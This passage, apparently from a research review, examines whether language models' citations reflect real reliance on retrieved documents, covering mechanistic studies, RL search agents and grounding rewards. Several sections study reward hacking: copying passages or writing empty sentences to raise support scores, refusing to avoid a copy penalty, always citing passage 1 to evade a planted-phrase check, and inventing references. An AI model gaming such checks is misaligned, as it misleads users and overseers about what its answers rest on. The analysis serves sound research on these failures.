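The results of these checks are combined at the answer token, "Kampala", where later components raise the score of "[" above that of the full stop. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The researchers had expected it to be central, since a citation that depends on having used the document should depend on how the model arrived at "Kampala". They therefore suggest that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel to answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names.

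### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether these components control citing by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant. A factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers. Applying a factor of 0.6 to the components whose disruption had most reduced citing removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

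Across the whole dataset, however, scaling up a combined set of components increased correct citations and slightly increased spurious ones, while scaling the set down reduced both. These components seem to control how readily the model cites. Adjusting them can correct a model that cites too little or too much, but doesn't make the model much better at telling which documents deserve a citation.

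The researchers also tested the same components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from more than one document. A response counted as correctly cited only if it cited every required document and no others. Scaling the components by 1.2 raised this rate from 0.1% to 2.4%, or from about 7 responses to about 163.

The starting rate is a poor measure of what the model can do, because the prompt was written for a single document and some responses used forms such as "from Document 1", which didn't count as citations. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave the same model a prompt with three examples. The model cited 98.9% of the required documents on questions that needed one document and 44.7% on a different set of questions that needed several.

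### Is citing separate from answering?

The evidence for separate processes is weaker than it looks, partly because patching can reveal only components that respond to a difference between the two runs' prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate the components that deal with the person, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

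The distractors in the citation experiment stated the same type of fact as the relevant documents, so the two runs differed mainly in names. If the model had also checked that the document was about capitals, that check would have succeeded in both runs and patching would have missed it. The experiment is good evidence that name matching matters, but it can't rule out other checks. A document such as "Uganda lies on the equator" would be a better test of whether a shared name is enough to trigger a citation.

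The finding about the answer token has a similar problem. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, the information about its choice of city is the same in both, so swapping it changes nothing.

Van Dort and Heuss compared a relevant document with an irrelevant one, but not a document the model used with one it ignored. Even when the document was relevant, the model could have gotten "Kampala" from its training instead. The components they found might therefore respond to the document's relevance, to the model's use of it, or to both. The prompt also asked the model to cite relevant documents, which partly calls for a mechanism that detects relevance.

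A closer test would keep the document relevant in every run. Researchers could edit the document to say that Jinja is the capital, then compare runs in which the model answers "Jinja" with runs in which it still answers "Kampala". If the citation components behaved the same way in both, the citation would not depend on whether the model had used the document. Different behavior would be harder to interpret, because the model might only be comparing its finished answer with the document.

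Name matching may also be part of how models answer. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its search component. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and varied the context:

| What the context said about Milan | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
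| It became Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| It became famous in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| It became famous, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It became Italy's capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The second context doesn't mention capitals, but ATLAS copied "Milan" from it. Across more than 1,200 questions, Farahani and Johansson found that the subject's name and the words for the relation had about the same effect on whether the model treated the context as relevant and therefore copied the answer from it.

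If Llama works similarly, the same match could lead it both to take the answer from the document and to cite it. The citation would then be a fairly good sign that Llama relied on the document, even though the match is a shallow cue. Farahani and Johansson don't know whether their result extends to ordinary chat models, which aren't trained together with a search component.

One HotpotQA result also suggests that citing and answering use some of the same components. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components that promote citing, the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 55% to 64%, which would not happen if the two processes were fully separate. On the simpler questions, the same kind of scaling hardly affected the answers, so any overlap may matter only when the model has to combine documents.

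### Finding the components that use the context

A direct test would compare the components that lead the model to add a citation with those that draw the answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the components that draw the answer, but other researchers have mapped components of this kind.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence of the context at a time and measure how far the model's predictions for its original answer shift:

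score of a sentence = sum over answer tokens of JSD(probabilities with full context ‖ probabilities without the sentence)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence used in MIRAGE. Its fixed upper limit makes scores easier to compare. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", the method identified a sentence saying mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and the shift was largest at the token "two".

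The researchers then measured how much the output of each head and MLP changed when they deleted the top-scoring sentence. The most affected heads were mainly in the higher layers, and the most affected MLPs in the middle and higher layers. As a check, they weakened the top five heads and top five MLPs in Qwen2-7B whenever these pushed the model away from the words of its answer. The share of answers that contradicted the correct answer, even though it was in the context, fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random components only reduced this share to 12.7% and made the answers less accurate overall.

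This research concerns reliance, because it traces how the answer depends on the context and ignores citation markers. Li and colleagues propose reporting that the model used no passage when every sentence has a very low score. As with other deletion tests, though, low scores may only mean that the model had already learned the fact in training.

Their component maps cover Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, so they can't be matched to the Llama results. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) maps the same Llama model. It identifies the 100 attention heads that contribute most when the model answers from supplied text and the 100 that contribute most when it answers from memory. Some heads in the first group specialise in copying words from the context, and their influence peaks in the later layers. A simple classifier using these copying heads distinguished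 copied answers from remembered ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

The researchers trained this classifier on contexts that contradict the model's memory, so Brink and colleagues' objection to such conflict experiments applies to it. Still, the result suggests that Llama has information about the source of its answer as it begins to respond, and a citation could in principle use that information. It is unknown whether head 8 in layer 15 is one of the copying heads. A large overlap between the two groups would be evidence against separate processes.

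Afendulev and colleagues found such a link in models that state their source in words. Changing source-related information in the cache also changed which source supplied the answer, even when the instructions favoured the other source.

### Whether the mechanism changes with model size

Van Dort and Heuss studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and the only research here that compares sizes asks a different question. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, looked for internal signs that a citation is wrong. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model judged whether each cited document backed its sentence. At each citation number they computed four scores:

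- how closely the model's state matches the document text it attends to
- how much attention goes to the very first token, which some researchers think helps models combine information
- how strongly the MLPs change the model's state, taken as a measure of memory
- how far the changes made by attention and by the MLPs point in the same direction

In the 3B model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, the second and third were also higher for correct citations, but the first was inconsistent and the fourth was lower in the best detector. Dassen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model cites correctly when reading and memory reinforce each other, while in the larger model the two contribute different information.

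The evidence for this change is thin. Of the three kinds of detector trained on the 8B model's scores, only one showed it. In the other two, the fourth score was higher for correct citations, as in the 3B model. Model size was also not the only difference, because the detectors used all the components of the 3B model but only the most predictive quarter of the 8B model's. The best 8B detector reached an AUROC of 0.74, and about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were in fact correct.

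A citation counts as correct here if the document supports the claim, even if the citation is post-rationalised. The stronger MLP activity may therefore reflect memory confirming what the model has read, as Dassen and colleagues interpret it, but it could also reflect the model remembering a fact and then finding a document that agrees. The MLP score also measures memory only loosely, since in van Dort and Heuss's account an MLP helps to match the names in the document and the question.

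Neither study examined a model before and after citation training. Van Dort and Heuss recommend that future work test models fine-tuned for RAG, among others. Their Llama results come from a chat model prompted to cite. Citation training could strengthen the model's reliance on matching names or replace it with a process that more closely tracks which sources the model used.

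## Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

Van Dort and Heuss studied a model at a single point in its training. Khan and Bhuyan compared models before and after training, though they looked at behaviour and not at internal components. They ran their planted-phrase test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers. A search agent decides when to search, reads the results, and may search again before it answers. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether rewarding right answers had also improved the agents' citations.

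### What the three rewards check

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, have the model work in turns. It reasons about the question, writes a search query between two tags and pauses. The system runs the search and adds the passages to the model's context. The model then reasons again, and either searches further or writes a short final answer. The reward for the whole run is a single check:

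reward = 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer; otherwise 0

Training then makes everything the model wrote in a successful run more likely, including its reasoning and queries. It doesn't do this for the text of the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, give partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × words in common / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

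If the reference answer is "Heath Ledger" and the agent writes "actor Heath Ledger", F1 is 0.8, whereas Search-R1's exact match would give 0. An answer that shares no words with the reference gets 0.1 if the agent used the tags correctly and 0 otherwise.

The third agent comes closer to a reward for evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, tell the model to copy out the relevant information from its search results, in the original wording, before it answers. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answers the question from the copied text:

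reward = F1 of the agent's answer + F1 of the other model's answer + format reward

The middle term measures whether the evidence is good enough for another reader, not whether the agent used it or even whether the text came from a passage. An agent that remembered the film could write "Heath Ledger played the Joker" as its evidence and get full credit. The evidence also has no passage numbers.

None of the three rewards has a term for citations, and the training prompts don't ask for them. The rewards do favour searching when the model doesn't know the answer, so any side effect of training is more likely to be on how much the agent relies on its sources than on how accurately it reports them.

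### Three agents against their base model

Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave all four models the same prompt and the same five passages per question. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their main measure is how often a sentence's citation moves to a retrieved but uncited passage after they insert four of the sentence's words into that passage.

Since the base model already does this, they subtract its rate from each agent's, a method called difference-in-differences:

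difference = (agent with plant − agent without) − (base model with plant − base model without)

On RAGTruth, for example, R-Search's citation followed the planted words in 52 of 879 cases (5.9%), and the base model's did in 25 of 864 (2.9%). Without the planted words, neither model cited the passage for that sentence. The difference is therefore (5.9 − 0) − (2.9 − 0) = 3.0 percentage points. A negative difference would mean that the planted words affected the agent's citations less than its base model's.

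| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Only R-Search's result on RAGTruth is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.8 points. No agent improved detectably on any dataset.

Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that training a model to answer correctly "teaches it nothing about citing honestly" is too strong. By their own estimate, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, the base model followed the plant 14% of the time, so a drop of that size would halve the rate. The confidence interval for Search-R1 there runs from −6.9 to +4.2, which is consistent with a considerable improvement. The estimates are more precise on RAGTruth, where the intervals for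 all three agents exclude an improvement of even one point, but the base rate there was only 2.9%.

R-Search did worse than its base model on all four datasets, so the result is less likely to be chance. But when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages, the difference on RAGTruth shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. R-Search also gave more answers in the required format than the base model did (346 against 291 on RAGTruth), so the two rates are based on partly different questions. Perhaps practice in copying evidence word for word made the agent more sensitive to matching words, but nobody has tested this.

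One of the experiment's two larger limits is that the agents couldn't search, although they had learned to answer by searching. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 30% for the base model, possibly because Search-R1 would normally have tried another query. The result may not apply to agents that choose their own evidence.

There is also no comparison model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning. The base model had no further training, so even a clear difference between it and the agents could come from the extra training or the data used, and couldn't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

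The planted-phrase test provides little evidence about reliance, so the agents may well take more of their answers from the passages than their base model does. Changing the facts in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did for the same base model, would test this.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Some later search agents do earn rewards for citations. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), training breaks a question into single steps and rewards the agent for supporting them with correct citations that connect to the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for citing documents that contain every step needed to reach the answer, and a penalty for irrelevant citations so that the agent can't simply cite everything it retrieved.

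Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained *DR Tulu*, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write long research reports. The model wraps each claim in tags that give the ID of a snippet from its search results. Most of the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question and keeps revising during training. A second language model scores the reports against these criteria.

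The citation reward is an extra. A language model splits the report into claims and judges each one:

- Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does.
- Precision is 1 if the cited snippets, taken together, are relevant to the claim, and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation scores 1.

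The two combine into an F1 score for each claim. The reward adds the average of these scores to a format term, the share of cited IDs that really exist:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × (existing IDs cited / all IDs cited)

Here is an invented report with three claims:

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A snippet that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
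| Second | A snippet that partly supports it, and a made-up ID | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Third | None, though it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.56, and two of the three IDs exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.60. A report whose citations all pointed to real but irrelevant snippets would still receive a reward of 0.4. Because the judge reads a claim's snippets together, an extra irrelevant citation may not lower the reward. ALCE's precision score is designed to detect such citations.

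Like ALCE's scores, the formula has no term for influence.

A separate format reward (for using answer tags, citing at least once and searching at least once) reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that. The model took longer to learn to support its claims with citations, but it improved a lot. On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5 after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6.

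It is hard to say how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues continued training the model from step 650, once with the citation reward and once without it. At step 1,300, the average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. They infer that the rubrics produced most of the gains.

That is reasonable for the overall quality of the reports, but the average is a poor measure of citation quality. Of the four benchmarks, only ScholarQA-CS2 directly scores citation precision and recall, which make up half of its score and so about an eighth of the average. If both had fallen by 8 points, the average would have fallen by only 1 point, and slightly better content could have offset the loss.

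The ScholarQA-CS2 score was nearly the same with the reward (86.4) as without it (86.7), so a collapse in citation quality is unlikely. But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that the model could do without it for another 650. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slowing training, then switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

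Neither version was tested with the cited snippets removed or altered, so the ablation can't show whether the reward changed how much the model relied on them.

### Rewarding the reasoning between search and answer

A different approach is to reward what the agent does with a passage before it answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three steps in a search agent's work:

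1. Does the reasoning call for the search query that follows it?
2. Does the reasoning after a search use the passages that came back?
3. Does the last piece of reasoning contain the final answer?

Agents rewarded only for right answers did well on the first step and worse on the second. On HotpotQA, a language model judged that Search-R1 made proper use of the passages 56% of the time, and ReSearch 59%. On Natural Questions, a version of Search-R1 with an added format reward answered slightly more questions correctly than the plain version (48.8% against 48.0%) but made proper use of the passages far less often (24% against 69%). The researchers read some of its output and found that it often moved on to the next query without discussing the search results.

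Their training method, VERITAS, adds small rewards for the second and third steps to Search-R1's:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × use of the passages + 0.02 × answer present in the last reasoning

The best version dropped the last term. Averaged over seven datasets, it scored 0.70 for using the passages, compared with 0.61 for Search-R1, and had an accuracy of 44.7%, compared with 43.1%.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large commercial model's judgments, because using the large one to judge every step of training was too expensive. The small model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but it both supplied the reward and scored the results. Some of the first gain may therefore come from the agent learning to produce what that model scores highly. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, though it is small.

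The researchers introduced the extra reward only after the first pass through the training data, and this timing mattered. When they applied it from the start, the score for using the passages rose further, to 0.77, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking. Accuracy was still no lower than plain Search-R1's, but the improvement seen with the delayed reward was gone.

VERITAS doesn't train citations, but its reward also compares texts, namely the passages an agent reads and the agent's reasoning. This comparison can detect an agent that ignores or contradicts what it has just read, but not one that already remembers what the passage contains.

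### A penalty for following planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a training reward, though they haven't tried it. During training, the system would take an answer, plant a few of its words in a passage it didn't cite, and run the model again. If the citation moved to the planted passage, the model would lose reward. The check requires some extra computation and a comparison of two outputs, but no judge.

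The penalty targets a real fault, but a model could avoid it without citing more honestly. The simplest way is to always cite passage 1. The system plants words only in passages that the answer didn't cite, so it would never plant them in passage 1, and the model would never change its citation in response. Refusing to answer would also work. Developers would have to combine the penalty with rewards for correct answers and supporting citations, so that a model using either strategy would earn less reward.

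A model could also learn to recognise the plants. In the existing test they are always the last four words of a passage, usually a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model could avoid them by ignoring the last few words of every passage. Varying the position and writing the plants as full sentences would make this harder, but would bring back the objection that the model is only following instructions. A passage about the Joker that ends with a full sentence naming Ledger as the actor does support the answer, so training a model not to cite it would be a mistake.

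If the developers get all of this right, the model would check whether a passage supports the whole claim instead of matching individual words. Its citations would be better and it would be harder to mislead, but it could still write every answer from memory and check the passages afterwards. The penalty would therefore not make the model's answers rely more on the passages it cites.

A reward for relying on evidence has to measure how the answer changes when the evidence is removed. *Search-G1* (2026) describes such a reward for search agents. It gives credit for depending on the retrieved text only when the model couldn't have answered without searching, and otherwise rewards a direct answer. Rerunning every answer without its evidence would be slow, so the system trains small predictors on the model's internal states to estimate the result, and updates them as the model changes. In the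 main comparisons, the agents depended more on their evidence and searched less, with competitive accuracy.

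## Rewards for supported sentences: EvidenceRL and the copying problem

Most developers who reward grounding compare the finished answer with the evidence and reward agreement, and few rerun the answer without the evidence. DR Tulu's developers used a language model to judge agreement. A small entailment model can make the same comparison with little enough compute to score every answer during training. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made such a score the largest part of a reward for medical and legal answers.

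### Scoring a diagnosis against the patient's record

In the medical task, a model reads an intensive-care patient's record and lists five heart diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a paragraph of reasoning. In the legal task, it picks one of four answers to a bar exam question and explains the choice. Training uses GRPO, with eight answers per case and this reward:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

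- **Format** is 1 if the output is valid JSON with the required fields, and 0 otherwise.
- **Correctness** is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match one in the patient's file. In the legal task, it is 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Grounding** measures how well the record supports the reasoning, according to an entailment model.

The entailment model checks the record one section at a time, because a whole record would exceed its input limit and dilute the relevant details. It reads the patient's main complaint and history together with one other section, such as an imaging report, and computes

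support = P(the text implies the reasoning) − P(the text contradicts the reasoning)

The score furthest from zero counts, whether positive or negative. Suppose the imaging report scores 0.7, the physical examination 0.2 and the heart tracing −0.4. The result is 0.7, which becomes 0.85 when rescaled to between 0 and 1. If all three top diagnoses get this score, two of them are correct and the format is valid, the reward is 1 + 0.67 + 2 × 0.85 = 3.37 out of a possible 4.

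Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gain in medical accuracy, and Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain in legal grounding. In this table, "supported" means a score above 0.5 and "contradicted" a score below −0.5:

| | Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | Legal, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 for medical) | 37.0 → 54.5 | 57.3 → 60.7 |
| Average grounding, from −100 to 100 | 45.3 → 77.0 | −1.7 → 18.9 |
| Correct and supported | 31.8% → 61.6% | 18.8% → 41.0% |
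| Correct but contradicted | 6.2% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 4.3% |
| Wrong and contradicted | 11.6% → 2.4% | 10.3% → 6.0% |

The legal test had only 173 questions, so the gain in accuracy is well within the margin of error. The medical gains were about as large on Llama-3.1-8B but much smaller on the three Gemma models. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose from 31% to 38%.

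Tamo and colleagues rescored the medical answers with a second entailment model that was not used in training. Under this scorer, training raised the share of correct and supported diagnoses by 1 to 16 points across five models, compared with 5 to 30 points under the original scorer. They attribute the difference to the second scorer's lack of medical training. The models may also have partly learned to write what the original scorer scores highly.

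"Grounding" here is an entailment score. The researchers never removed or altered part of a record to see whether the diagnosis changed. This is a serious gap because the model writes each diagnosis before its reasoning, and the letter of each legal answer before its explanation. The written reasoning therefore can't have produced the answer, and a model could raise its grounding score by describing the record more carefully without changing the diagnosis. A diagnosis must depend partly on the patient's record to be more accurate than a guess based on how common each disease is, but a model may well answer a bar exam question from what it learned about the law in training.

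A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence either. For one patient, a fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned a troponin level of 4.67, an abnormal stress test and clots in the heart, all of which were in the record, but it scored −0.35. The EvidenceRL model's reasoning also cited the troponin level and the stress test, along with a blocked artery, and scored 0.93.

### Did imitation teach only the format?

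Tamo and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning. In their ablation, fine-tuned models still gave plausible diagnoses, but average grounding fell to 0.021 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.003 on Gemma-3-12B, on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that imitating examples teaches a model the format of citing evidence without teaching it to use the evidence. Their full results give a more mixed picture:

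| Model | F1 before → after fine-tuning | Grounding before → after (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 49.1 | 45.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 47.2 | 19.4 → 24.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 46.0 → 47.7 | −2.2 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.3 → 35.2 | 46.9 → 8.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 39.9 | 34.3 → 2.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 33.8 | 21.5 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 36.6 | 37.1 → 1.2 |

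Grounding rose on two of the seven models, with a large gain on GPT-oss-20B. The four models whose grounding collapsed also became less accurate. The paper describes Gemma-3-27B's F1 as similar after fine-tuning, but it fell by more than 15 points. These results look more like fine-tuning that went badly on some models than a general limit of imitation.

The examples contained enough evidence, since the researchers kept one only if at least two of its top three diagnoses were both correct and supported.

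One result from the ablation also fits the idea that ordinary rewards can indirectly encourage models to use the evidence. Rewarding only format and correctness raised grounding on all three models tested, for instance from 45.3 to 56.4 on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the grounding reward raised it further, to 77.0, but lowered F1 by 3 points.

### Why copying raises the reward

A model can also earn a high support score by repeating its evidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using multi-sentence answers based on retrieved passages. They start from a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judges the passages to support. They call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

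Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, *s_c* the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and *s_a* the share of authored sentences that it accepts. Then

reward = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

The reward is therefore the support rate of the authored sentences plus the copied share times the gap between the two rates. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B authored on ASQA and 4.2% of those it copied, which gives

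reward = 0.847 + 0.111 × ρ

If the model goes from copying a quarter of its sentences to copying three quarters, the reward rises from 0.875 to 0.930, even though its authored sentences are no more reliable. Human labels on RAGTruth also show errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap between the two kinds of sentence isn't due only to the checker.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. The reward on ASQA rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, the share of expected short answers that appear in the response, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence.

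### Penalties that moved the problem elsewhere

The researchers tried two penalties to reduce copying. A KL penalty, which is a standard method, lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. A copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words. They also tried DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the same support score, including one version in which the two answers in each pair copied almost equally.

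The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
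| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 words | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, equal copying in pairs | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The KL penalty kept copying steady, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. With the copy penalty, the model refused to answer most questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer" contains no copied text, and the checker evidently accepted most of these refusals, since the reward stayed at 92%. Across all the models and datasets tested, nearly half of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

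Even when copying isn't penalized, a model can take a different shortcut to a high reward. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with plain GRPO, settled on sentences such as "A film was made." It copied less than 5% of its words and its reward reached 99.8%, but its exact match fell to 0.5%.

Other rewards based on entailment have produced much less copying. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports the word overlap between each sentence a medical system wrote and the evidence that best supports it. The overlap score was 0.34 after training with the entailment reward, 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.26 when the reward covered only outcomes. EvidenceRL's correctness reward should discourage empty answers, because a model that names no plausible diagnosis loses reward. But that reward gives the model no reason to avoid copying from the record into its reasoning, and Tamo and colleagues don't report how much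 of the reasoning was copied.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO, which scores the whole answer and then reinforces or discourages every sentence in it equally. In a sample of answers from before training, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, 76% of the authored sentences that were supported and informative, and 59% of the empty ones.

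Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately:

1. Sample eight answers to a question and split them into sentences.
2. Give no credit to any copied sentence.
3. Give no credit to any sentence that the checker accepts with only the question in view.
4. For each remaining sentence, take the checker's probability *p* that the passages support it, and compute credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, or 0 if *p* is below 0.5.
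5. Subtract the average credit of all the sentences sampled for that question, and divide by the standard deviation.
6. Use the result to reinforce or discourage that sentence alone.

Here is an invented example with only two answers, A and B. The checker accepts all three sentences in A and two of the three in B, so GRPO favours A:

| Answer | Sentence | *p* | GRPO | ASC credit | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
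| A | Copied | 0.99 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| A | Empty | 0.97 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| A | Authored and supported | 0.95 | +1.0 | 0.93 | +1.17 |
| B | Authored and supported | 0.95 | −1.0 | 0.93 | +1.17 |
| B | Authored, support less certain | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.68 | +0.60 |
| B | Authored and unsupported | 0.20 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.98 |

GRPO reinforces the copied and empty sentences in A and discourages the two good ones in B, while ASC reinforces the three good sentences and discourages the rest. A refusal also earns nothing if the checker rejects it or accepts it based on the question alone.

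In tests on four models and five datasets, three of which were not used in training, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38%, as judged by a separate language model. It raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. The alternatives, including the KL and copy penalties, lowered the error rate by 31% to 36%, but nearly always with more copying, more refusals, or shorter or emptier answers. With ASC, Qwen3.5-9B wrote slightly longer answers on ASQA and copied fewer words (29%), and its exact match stayed within a point of the original.

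Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC, but the drop was smaller than the automatic judge's. They checked one authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions. The unsupported share fell from 33.2% for the original Llama-3.1-8B to 24.8% after ASC, a relative drop of about a quarter, compared with 38% according to the automatic judge for the same model and dataset.

ASC has a drawback when the passages don't contain the answer, because it doesn't train the model to say so. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and on those questions the judge usually preferred the refusal.

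### Copying is a form of reliance

A model that reproduces a long run of words from a passage probably took them from the passage rather than from memory, and editing the passage would help confirm this. A copied sentence with an accurate citation would therefore usually be causally grounded. The problem with the copying that GRPO produced was that the answers were less useful, since they left out much of what the reader had asked for.

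Some researchers encourage copying for this reason. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses preference optimisation to train a model to favour answers that copy heavily from the context. On three datasets, this model was more accurate than one trained on ordinary RAG answers filtered for faithfulness. The researchers interpret this as the model learning to prioritise retrieved text over its own knowledge.

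ASC instead favours sentences whose origin is harder to establish. As with other support rewards, a remembered fact earns full credit if a passage agrees with it. The test for empty sentences removes the passages only from the checker's input, so it can't show what the model would have written without them. Pham and colleagues didn't run the models without the passages either, so they can't tell whether ASC increased reliance on the passages or only taught the models which of their memories the passages support. They also told the models not to use citation markers, so the experiment provides no evidence about reporting accuracy.

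### Asking for sources when the model has none

A reward might also favour citations just for being present. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigated whether this could explain why models invent references. The models studied had no retrieved passages, so they had to produce every reference from memory.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before any model was given the questions. The 900 questions were divided equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third concerned well-known sources, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no real source. The models came from three families, each saved at four points: before any post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation, and at final release.

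Each of these 12 versions answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one requested at least two citations, one allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one requested a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi then checked the references against databases of papers and court cases, and used a language model with web search to check those that the databases couldn't confirm.

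This table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference:

| | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After any post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Answer length doesn't explain the increase. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate for post-trained models was about 45%.

The untrained models in the top row seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they are more honest. The fall in that row depends on which models are included. Naboulsi later added three versions, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt requested citations. With all 15 versions, the rate before post-training hardly changed (11.9% to 10.1%), while the rate after post-training still rose from 35% to 75%.

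Part of that rise comes from the number of references, because post-trained models cited more when asked to, and a single invented reference was enough to count against an answer. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio between the two groups' responses from 6.75 to 2.28.

To see whether a careless reward could encourage this behaviour, Naboulsi built a simple scorer that rated answers only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format. It scored the final version of a model above the base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so the scores depended mostly on quantity.

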